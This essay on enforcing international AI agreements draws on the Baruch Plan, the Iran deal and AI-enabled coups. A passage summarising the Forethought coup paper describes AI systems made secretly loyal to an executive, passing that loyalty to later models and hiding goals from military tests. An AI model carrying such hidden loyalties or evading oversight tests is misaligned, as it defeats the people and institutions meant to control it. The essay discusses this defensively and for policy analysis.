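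Witnesses may be the best hope of finding a hidden site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even a secret state project needs many people, from researchers to the technicians who maintain the cooling. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot false claims. They also suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that nobody can tell who has reported a false claim. Rewards could also encourage employees to come forward.

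These methods will get weaker. As AI takes over engineering work, a secret project will need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI engineers to report violations too, but whoever ran the project could remove that behavior. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a project needs. Suppose a decisive project would take 4 million chips today and the number halves every year. A leader with a million hidden chips would have enough in two years without obtaining more.

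A leader in AI is also harder to check than an ordinary state if its own companies design or make the chips, because the lagging party would then depend partly on the leader's production records. The lagging party should seek access to the records of foreign factories and of the firms that supply memory and chipmaking machines, so that it can estimate how many chips the leader could have made.

A ban on secret research would be even harder to check, because a promising idea is easier to hide than a data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods that might help, including a group aimed at covert projects. The number of methods doesn't show how safe a lagging party is, since a violator needs to find only one gap that all the methods share.

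### Inspecting without taking secrets

The leader has good reason to worry that a rival's inspectors could copy its models, learn how it trains them or find out which data centers its armed forces depend on. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because Saddam Hussein feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. Similar fears about trade secrets helped keep an inspection system out of the Biological Weapons Convention.

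Harack and colleagues propose checking the leader's models without letting the other side see them:

1. When the leader trains or runs a model, its equipment produces a short code calculated from the data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The leader later takes the data to a data center in a neutral country, which both sides have inspected and guard together.
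3. Computers there recalculate the code to confirm that the leader has brought the same data.
4. They run the agreed tests and release only the results, such as "pass" or "fail."

Limiting the output makes it very hard to steal a model this way. A large model might take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, while a yes-or-no answer contains one bit. Even 1,000 answers a day for ten years would carry less than a millionth of the model. But a few bits could reveal a smaller secret, such as whether the leader had trained a model on data about a particular weapon. So the leader would want to examine each test, while the lagging party would want to keep some tests secret so that the leader could not prepare for them. One compromise is to have other trusted software check the secret tests for attempts to extract information.

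For disputes the software could not settle, Harack and colleagues suggest sending in human experts as a last resort. The experts would then live apart from most of society for a time so that they could not pass on what they had seen.

No neutral data center of this kind exists yet. Harack and colleagues think construction could start right away, but say that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) still describes new tools as something that could make it possible to check compliance without exposing secrets. Until those tools are ready, the leader and the lagging party would have to decide how much secrecy to give up in exchange for assurance. They could start with chip counts and visits to civilian data centers, which expose less than tests of military models.

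### Checking the devices that bind the leader

The lagging party also has to make sure that the leader has not disabled its own restraints. For chips held abroad as collateral, inspectors could choose some at random and have them perform a calculation that only working chips could finish in time. For chips with built-in locks, inspectors could look for broken seals and try to run a forbidden task. If the leader had secretly replaced 5 percent of the locked chips, checking 60 at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one replacement.

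A switch that cuts power to military data centers is harder to test, because the test would interrupt their work. The two sides could test one section at a time, chosen at random on the day of the test. The leader would object that this left the section briefly defenseless, so the leader might accept only a few tests a year.

The leader might also refuse entry just when there is something to find. In nuclear inspections, states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A guarantee should go further and make refusal itself a breach, with its own penalty, so that the lagging party does not have to prove what inspectors would have found.

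### Acting in time

Inspectors can only report a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where a powerful violator may have a veto. If the leader's project had already succeeded and the leader no longer needed its partners, proving the breach would do little to help them.

Suppose a hidden project would take a year to give the leader a decisive advantage. Inspections every three months might not find it until the end of the third month. If the two governments then argued about the evidence for four months, and an embargo took another six to cause serious harm, that harm would come a month too late. Constant monitoring that found the project after one month would leave a month to spare. But if AI shortened the project to six months, the embargo would fail even if inspectors found the project on its first day.

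Arguments over evidence can last much longer than that. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years. To save time, the parties could agree in advance on what would follow an unclear finding. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from a request for an explanation to a closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers and a partial penalty. The lagging party should insist on a short deadline for each step, and on a shutdown that starts before the argument is settled.

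## Deciding who gives up what first: the Baruch Plan

Inspectors can start work only after the leader opens its sites, and each side would like the other to move first. The lagging party wants inspections, payments and collateral in place before it stops training advanced models. The leader wants that training to stop before it hands over anything it can't take back. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1946, when the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons and offered to give them up. Both governments said they wanted to abolish the bomb, but they could not agree on the order of the steps.

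### An international owner for dangerous work

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee left most of the work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. That March the board set out its proposal, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

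*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, predicted that a ban on the bomb would fail even if inspectors enforced it, partly because the first stages of producing nuclear fuel are the same for a power plant and a bomb. It therefore proposed that the United Nations create an Atomic Development Authority to do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would control uranium mining, run the plants that made bomb material and carry out any research on explosives. Countries could still run safer reactors under license. If anyone else started dangerous work, that would be a warning in itself, without anyone having to prove what the work was for.

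The Authority would have been too weak to defend its plants against the countries where they stood. The consultants therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance." If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, so the others would have time to respond.

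The consultants said much less about the transition. The Authority had to gain control of uranium first, but they treated the order of most other steps as a separate question for diplomats to negotiate, while acknowledging that it might decide whether countries accepted the plan. The report also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would be "in a favorable position" because it would still have atomic plants on its soil. That assurance could also give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the plan.

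### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented it on June 14, 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded that violators face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto. The consultants had avoided discussing enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

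The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch explained that a country would need "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up such weapons.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, the N.Z. Press Association's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY* reported. Two committees would study how to share information and prevent misuse.

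| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and brings it under control | Countries sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the ban taking effect |
| When controls begin | Before the United States disarms | After the ban, once countries agree on them |
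| Who punishes violators | The treaty's members, without a veto | Each country under its own laws, with the Security Council's veto intact |

The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and in December Gromyko agreed that inspectors could make their routine decisions by majority vote. But he still wanted to start with the ban and to have a veto over punishment.

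On December 30 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a triumph for the American plan. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan never took effect.

### Why each side rejected the other's order

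Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. A successful secret program could then have given the Soviet Union a nuclear monopoly. The United States would also have lost its main way to offset the larger Soviet army. By April 1946, the United States had discharged nearly 7 million soldiers and was relying more on nuclear weapons as a result, according to a 1972 congressional study available on govinfo.

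Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb program while the United States kept its weapons. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. If Washington then found fault with the controls, it could withdraw and keep both its bombs and what it had learned about Soviet mines and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto" in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the negotiations and their lessons for AI.

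A survey of Soviet uranium deposits and atomic facilities could also have helped the United States attack. Several American generals wanted to use force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but military planners knew too little about Soviet sites to choose targets.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, recognized the problem in July 1946. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantage was American ignorance of its scientific progress and uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

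The public argument was mostly about the veto, which mattered less than the order in which each side would give things up. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond in any way they chose, including war, whatever the Security Council did. Baruch had emphasized the veto so much that he found it hard to compromise. But even if he had conceded the point, the Soviet Union would still have had to reveal its secrets before the United States disarmed.

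### Competing explanations of the failure

Some historians blame the terms for the plan's failure. Gregg Herken, author of *The Winning Weapon*, emphasizes how hawkish Baruch's version was. It removed the veto and threatened violators with punishment, which made an unequal bargain look like an ultimatum. But the Acheson-Lilienthal plan also let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process, so milder language might not have been enough.

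Another explanation for the plan's failure is bad timing. John Lewis Gaddis describes growing insecurity on both sides in 1945 and 1946. In the months before Baruch spoke, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their deadline to leave, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before the war ended. An offer then would have come from an ally that did not yet have a working bomb, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have trusted it.

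David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. He did approve inspection in November 1946, but Holloway cautions in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that this does not show Stalin thought an agreement was possible or desirable. The approval also made the Soviet alternative look more reasonable. Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his either.

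Other historians question American sincerity. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of success and was negotiating mainly for appearances. It was also backing out of a wartime promise of nuclear cooperation with Britain. But Maddock's charge does not fit the consultants, who seem to have believed that their plan could work.

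Barton Bernstein blames the two governments more evenly, arguing that neither would take the risks the other required. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that there were more than enough causes for failure. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, though a very different balance of power or a different Soviet leader might have.

These explanations overlap. Stalin may have been determined to build a bomb partly because he expected the United States to keep its own. If so, a fairer order of concessions might have changed his mind, but neither government proposed one at the United Nations, so we can't tell from the negotiations. They do show that a lagging state with a good chance of catching up may prefer its own program to the leader's promise. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the vote.

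### Lessons for powerful technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode. The most encouraging is that governments will consider radical proposals when a technology frightens them enough. In 1946 the American government formally offered to put its most powerful weapon under international control, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. But the offer depended on supporters with different motives. Baruch and his advisers wanted a deal only if the United States had to give up little, and they lost interest when the Soviet Union asked for more.

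Secrecy also led to poor decisions. In January 1946 one group of American war planners assumed it could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone build a bomb, although the basic science was public and the hard part was industrial. Officials therefore misjudged how much their lead was worth and how long it would last. A leader in AI that overestimates its lead will demand too much, and a lagging party that underestimates that lead will refuse too readily.

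Influential scientists put too much faith in a technical solution. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied partly on "denaturing," or mixing nuclear fuel with another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants admitted that the method was imperfect, and it has never worked as they hoped. Tamper-proof chips could disappoint in the same way if negotiators build a guarantee around them before anyone has shown that the chips can resist a determined state.

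Zaidi and Dafoe struggle to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. They also warn that a government that merely starts to cooperate may reveal technical information, offend its allies or raise public hopes that it cannot meet. These harms often come early, while the benefits depend on completing the cooperation.

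### Dividing the exchange into steps

Two sides that don't trust each other can divide a large exchange into small ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of two people who each promise a large gift to charity if the other gives too. Each may suspect that the other will cheat, but if they take turns making small gifts, neither risks more than one small gift at a time.

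The steps must be small enough that a party would gain less by cheating on any one of them than it would lose by ending cooperation. Suppose a party could gain 100 in all by breaking the deal, and continued cooperation is worth 30 to it at every stage (again, the numbers are invented). In a single exchange, it would gain 100 by cheating and lose 30, so it would cheat. With three equal steps, it could gain about 33 at each one, so it would still cheat. With four, it could gain only 25, so it would do better to continue.

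If cooperation were worth only 10, the deal would need ten steps. If inspectors needed three months to confirm each step, four steps would take a year and ten would take two and a half years.

The last step still fails, because once the other side has made its final concession, a party that expects nothing more from the deal gains 25 by cheating and loses nothing. If the other side foresees this, it will withhold that concession, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

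The party must therefore keep receiving something of value after the last step. Suppose completing the deal brings it 3 a year indefinitely, starting the following year, and it values each year's benefit at nine tenths of the previous year's. Those benefits are worth 27 at the time of the last step, which is more than the 25 it could gain by cheating. If the benefits are only 1 a year, they are worth 9, so the last step can be no larger than 9 and the deal needs at least five steps instead of four.

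This suggests making the largest concessions early and the smallest last. Baruch's plan did the opposite, because the United States would have given up its bombs only after the Soviet Union had made most of its own concessions. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan did offer a safeguard that would last beyond the final step, because once the Authority had plants in the Soviet Union, an American breakout would have risked the Soviets seizing them. But this would have reassured Stalin only if the plants were running before he gave up his own program, and the consultants had left that timing to negotiation.

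Small steps also need to be about equally easy for each side to undo. A government can reopen a closed laboratory, but it cannot take back the location of a mine once it has told a rival. An agreement on AI might therefore start with both sides revealing information at the same time, and then give the lagging party something it could keep in return for each pause. The schedule below is only an illustration.

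| Step | Lagging party | Leader | If the deal ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its AI chips | Declares its own chips at the same time | Each knows more about the other, and neither has lost any capacity |
| 2 | Seals a quarter of its chips | Delivers finished medical and energy technology | The lagging party reopens its chips and keeps the technology |
| 3 | Seals another quarter | Transfers shares and a working copy of an older model | The lagging party has lost time but has a model it can run |
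| 4 | Stops training its most advanced models | Begins yearly payments and places chips abroad as collateral | The leader loses its collateral, and the lagging party restarts its program |

After the fourth step, the leader would still have reasons to continue, because it would earn income from the chips abroad and benefit from its rival's pause. The lagging party would have to keep its sealed chips in working order and its engineers in practice.

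### Where AI differs from the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one episode is weak evidence, and they list many ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Several of these differences make it harder to agree on the order of steps. They think a state can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous AI project, and can control nuclear materials with less disruption to industry. The world had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas governments may have to decide how to control a future technology before it does comparable damage.

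The value of nuclear weapons also levels off. A state that can always retaliate gains little from extra warheads, so two nuclear powers can stay in balance even if one has more. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so an exchange of steps could become unbalanced before it is complete. In the earlier example, there is still 50 to gain from cheating after two of the four steps. If progress in AI then doubled that to 100, the two sides would need four more steps instead of two.

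Spreading facilities among countries would also give less warning of a seizure's consequences with AI than with nuclear plants. A government that seized a nuclear plant in 1946 would have needed about a year to make bombs, but one that seized a data center holding a trained model could start using it almost immediately. This is another reason for partners in a joint project to keep working copies of the model at home.

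A guarantee for AI has some advantages over the Baruch Plan. Atomic energy had no clear economic value in 1946, so the United States had few profits to share during the transition. AI already earns money, so a leader could attach a payment to every step of the transition. The United States also offered to give up its technology altogether, which an AI leader would not have to do. The leader might also accept a narrower deal than the one Baruch wanted. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), which compares the Baruch Plan with efforts to control superintelligent AI, suggests that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. Governments later agreed on more limited nuclear controls, including the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

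Payments spread over decades are also a long series of small steps with no obvious last one. But a decisive strategic advantage would create an unscheduled last step, and only the leader might know when it was coming. The lagging party should therefore make each hard-to-reverse concession only after receiving something that would keep its value if the payments stopped the next day.

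## Guarding against new leaders and seizures of power

A guarantee that pays out over decades will outlast the government that signs it. Later governments may dislike the promise or not know it exists. Britain faced both problems after the Second World War, when the United States ended the nuclear cooperation that President Roosevelt had promised to continue.

### Britain's nuclear partnership

In the summer of 1941, Britain was ahead of the United States in working out how to build an atomic bomb. That October, Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took about two months to reply, and the projects stayed separate, partly because British officials doubted American security. By mid-1942 the Americans were overtaking the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's early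 work was "a dwindling asset" and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger. By the end of the year, Roosevelt's advisers had persuaded him to go ahead alone and tell Britain only what it could use during the war.

Churchill regained access through the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed in secret on August 19, 1943. They agreed that the two countries would pool their work, and that neither would use the bomb against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. The agreement also let the president limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. Britain then gave up hope of building its own bomb during the war and sent many of its best nuclear scientists to the United States.

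The Quebec Agreement was mainly about winning the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders signed a memorandum agreeing to continue full collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement."

Roosevelt died the following April. Only two of his advisers had known about the Hyde Park memorandum, and one of them remembered it poorly. When British officials raised it in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy. The memorandum used the project's British code name, "Tube Alloys," and someone had apparently filed it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, thinking it concerned ships' guns or boilers. The British sent a photocopy, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, doubted it was genuine.

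In November 1945 President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, promised "full and effective cooperation." But a longer memorandum from the same talks limited this to basic research, and in April 1946 Truman told Attlee that the United States had no duty to help Britain build an atomic plant. Congress did not know about either wartime agreement, and the recent exposure of a British physicist as a Soviet spy had made sharing even harder to defend. That summer Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, and British scientists lost access to papers they had written.

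Britain still had a veto over American use of the bomb. The United States had obtained British consent in July 1945, before bombing Hiroshima. But members of Congress were furious when they learned of the veto in May 1947, and Britain gave it up in January 1948 in a new agreement that allowed only a limited exchange of information.

Britain restored the partnership by showing that it could build the weapons alone. Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to make a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen device, and it still did not reopen the exchange. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching Sputnik, the first satellite. Congress relaxed the McMahon Act in 1958, and that July the two governments signed the agreement under which they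 still share nuclear technology.

The British scientists returned from their wartime work with much of the knowledge Britain needed, which the United States could not take back, though they had gaps in areas such as working with plutonium. A lagging party in AI would also benefit from having its engineers inside the leader's project. But Britain took almost 11 years to get from deciding to build an atomic bomb to having a hydrogen bomb, and it was never in danger of an American attack. A lagging party in AI might have less time and face a less friendly leader.

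### When intentions change

A restrained leader could later turn aggressive, a risk Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival can't rely much on anyone's past restraint.

The earlier test for preventive war applies here. A rival should hold off from attacking only if p, the chance of such a change, is no greater than c/V, where c is its loss from war and V is its loss from being dominated. If c is 20 and V is 100, the limit is 20 percent. All the numbers in this chapter's illustrations are invented.

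A small risk at each election can add up to more than the 20 percent limit over several. If each change of government has a 10 percent chance of bringing in aggressive leaders, the chance that at least one does so passes 20 percent at the third change and reaches 41 percent at the fifth. For five changes to stay within the limit, each could carry a risk of no more than about 4.4 percent.

This calculation treats the outcome as settled once an aggressive government takes power. That makes sense for domination, which a later government might be unable or unwilling to reverse, but a later government could resume missed payments.

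If the penalty would deter even an aggressive government, the rival has much less reason to care who wins the next election. Drafters should therefore set the penalty high enough to deter the most aggressive successor that seems plausible, even if that looks excessive for the present government.

Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can also help, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about the leader's aims. This evidence is weak, since an aggressive government can also say reassuring things. It is most useful while the rival still has time to respond to a change in tone.

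### The American withdrawal from the Iran deal

The United States stayed in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran for less than three years. The Obama administration negotiated it as a political commitment rather than a treaty, which would have required the support of two thirds of the senators present. Before the negotiations ended, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen." Most members of Congress opposed the final deal, but Senate Democrats blocked a resolution against it.

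Iran carried out its largest concessions early. By January 2016 it had shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia, removed around two thirds of its installed centrifuges, and filled a reactor core with concrete. In return it regained access to frozen money and could sell more oil.

On May 8, 2018, President Trump withdrew from the deal and began to restore American sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump objected that some of those limits would expire, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

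The other five powers stayed in the deal, but this did little for Iran, because the United States could punish foreign companies that traded with Iran. The French oil company Total left a major gas project, and Iran's oil exports collapsed. The snapback of UN sanctions was designed to punish a breach by Iran, so when the United States broke the deal, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too. It began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, using centrifuges it had stored rather than destroyed, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to a much higher level than before the deal.

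When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American officials replied that they could not bind a future president, and the talks failed. The 2018 withdrawal had therefore made any later American promise less credible, even one from a president who wanted to keep it.

### Democracies and autocracies

Democracies replace their leaders more often, but with more warning. Trump had campaigned against the Iran deal, so Iran knew before the 2016 election that the deal was at risk. A lagging party can read the opposition's program, talk to its leaders and delay a concession until after the vote. Courts and legislatures may also slow a new government, which is partly why Ikenberry expects democracies to make more binding commitments.

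An autocrat may stay in office for the whole life of an agreement. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and faces no term limit as president. But an autocrat can also change his mind, and few people can stop him. In October 1957 the Soviet Union, under Nikita Khrushchev, promised to give China a sample atomic bomb and related technical data. In June 1959, still under Khrushchev, it refused to deliver the bomb, and the following year it withdrew its technical advisers from China. China then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1964.

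A succession in an autocracy can change policy more abruptly than an election. When Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, Russia and Austria had been fighting Prussia together for years. Her successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king, and within months he made peace, returned the territory Russia had conquered and changed sides.

Neither democracy nor autocracy is clearly safer for the lagging party. If a democracy changes government five times in 20 years, with a 5 percent chance of betrayal each time, the total risk is 23 percent. An autocracy with one succession in that period is no safer if that succession carries a 23 percent risk, and the ruler could also change his mind. Outsiders may struggle to estimate either risk, because they often don't know who will succeed him or what that person wants.

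### Seizing power with AI

A leader's government could also change hands illegally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. The paper is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is far beyond the systems of 2025.

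Even dictators currently depend on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 people, each 95 percent likely to go along. The chance that all of them do is less than 1 percent. If machines do most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, the chance rises to about 60 percent.

Forethought describes three ways this could happen:

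- **Open loyalty to one leader.** During a crisis, an army might rush to replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody had decided which came first, the robots might follow an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the same loyalty on to later ones, including the ones that the army eventually buys.
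- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military robots or find weaknesses in the constitution.

Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but only as demonstrations. In a real plot, such a model would have to pass the army's tests. Forethought thinks those tests could miss the hidden goal if the company's AI was much more advanced than the examiners' tools. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

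Under international law, a guarantee made by treaty would still bind the state after a coup. But the new rulers could remove the judges, legislators and officers who might have made the state pay. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' foreign debts in early 1918, a few months after seizing power. More than a million French savers held Russian bonds. In the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million in compensation, a small fraction of what the bonds had been worth.

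Many new rulers honor old promises because they want recognition, loans or aid. The day after Egypt's president resigned in February 2011, the generals who took over announced that they would respect the country's treaties. Egypt was receiving more than $1 billion a year in American military aid, partly because of its peace treaty with Israel. Rulers with a decisive advantage wouldn't need such help. Forethought warns that a group taking over the leading country in AI might then be able to control the rest of the world, and might stay in power indefinitely.

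Even a small risk of a coup can make a guarantee unacceptable. In the earlier example, five changes of government, each with a 4.4 percent risk, were enough to reach the rival's 20 percent limit. Adding a 0.5 percent chance each year of a coup by people who would break the promise would raise the total risk over 20 years to about 28 percent.

A coup could also happen in a lagging country. American law restricts aid to a country after a military coup against an elected government. A guarantee should state in advance whether the leader may suspend payments after a coup and, if so, who would hold the money. Otherwise, the leader could use any disputed election as an excuse to stop paying.

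### Making a coup harder

Forethought recommends that AI companies train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or insert secret loyalties. Independent teams should test whether the systems follow these rules and search the models, training data and code for hidden goals. Security should be strong enough to stop the company's own executives, and several outside groups should have access to its most capable models.

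Governments should require these measures and train enough experts, in both the executive and the legislature, to check them. They should also buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to seize power.

Using several suppliers helps only if the loyal systems would resist the disloyal ones. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of selling secretly disloyal systems. With one supplier, the risk of a successful coup is 5 percent. With three, the risk falls to 0.7 percent if a coup needs disloyal systems from at least two suppliers, but rises to 14 percent if one supplier's third of the army could win while the rest stood by. The army therefore has to plan how the loyal systems would respond to a revolt.

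A joint international project could also increase the danger. Forethought advises against putting all advanced AI development into one central project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks, because whoever captured the project would face no rival with comparable systems. Including foreign engineers and keeping working copies of the model in other countries would reduce this risk as well as protect the partners' shares.

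The lagging party can't enforce most of these safeguards inside the leader's country, but it has allies there. Voters may not care whether a foreign rival receives a share of the gains, but legislators, judges, generals and competing companies all stand to lose if one person seizes power. A government might therefore accept limits on its own military AI for domestic reasons, even if it would reject the same limits as a concession to a rival. These limits need to be in place before AI systems are capable enough to help with a coup, because a president or chief executive planning one would try to remove them first.

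### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can drop a promise without a coup or a new chief executive. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. A new version removed this commitment, effective February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update to the policy so far.

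Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly on AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. Third, some safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible."

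Anthropic also argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

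Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared," and to grade its own progress. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Separate commitments apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. The policy has continued to change, and the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

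According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change as AI did. It announced the change openly and said that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen.

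The pledge was easy to drop because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce it. Anthropic wrote the policy, could revise it, and judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. Investors could at least bargain over OpenAI's profit cap, but the public had no contract with Anthropic. The pledge also had no terms for the most predictable problem, that competitors would not pause.

A state that promises a share of its AI income could make a similar argument if a third country began to catch up, saying that it could no longer afford both the payments and the effort to stay ahead. A guarantee should cover this case explicitly, so that the leader doesn't decide for itself whether competition excuses it from paying. For example, the guarantee could let the leader postpone part of a payment, with interest, once an outside panel agrees that its lead has narrowed.

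### Making a promise outlast its signers

A ratified treaty has a legal standing that a secret memorandum or a president's word lacks. The Iran deal probably could not have been ratified, since 34 senators can defeat a treaty. Even a ratified treaty may not last, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Congress can override a treaty in domestic law with a later statute. A lagging party should therefore ask for a law that authorizes the payments and forbids the president to end them without Congress's approval. A new president would then need a majority in both houses to stop them legally.

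Publicity might have helped Britain. Churchill said in 1954 that Senator Brien McMahon had told him there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. But Truman's officials had seen both wartime agreements and still interpreted them narrowly, and Congress was angry when it learned of the British veto. Anthropic's pledge was public from the start. Publicity is more useful for exposing opposition early. If Congress had rejected the Quebec Agreement in 1943, Britain would have known not to rely on American help after the war. Wartime secrecy prevented Britain from finding this out, but a promise to share the gains from AI need not be secret.

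Requiring several people or bodies to approve any change can protect a promise from a single new leader. If each of three bodies has a 30 percent chance of wanting to end the payments, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is under 3 percent. But one election can give the same party control of several bodies, as in 2016, when the Republicans won the presidency and kept both houses of Congress. The approvers should include people with long, overlapping terms and some who live outside the leader's country. They also need to control something the leader wants. The United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb without Britain's consent, but Britain had no physical means of stopping it. A foreign government that holds the leader's chips or part of a decryption key can withhold them.

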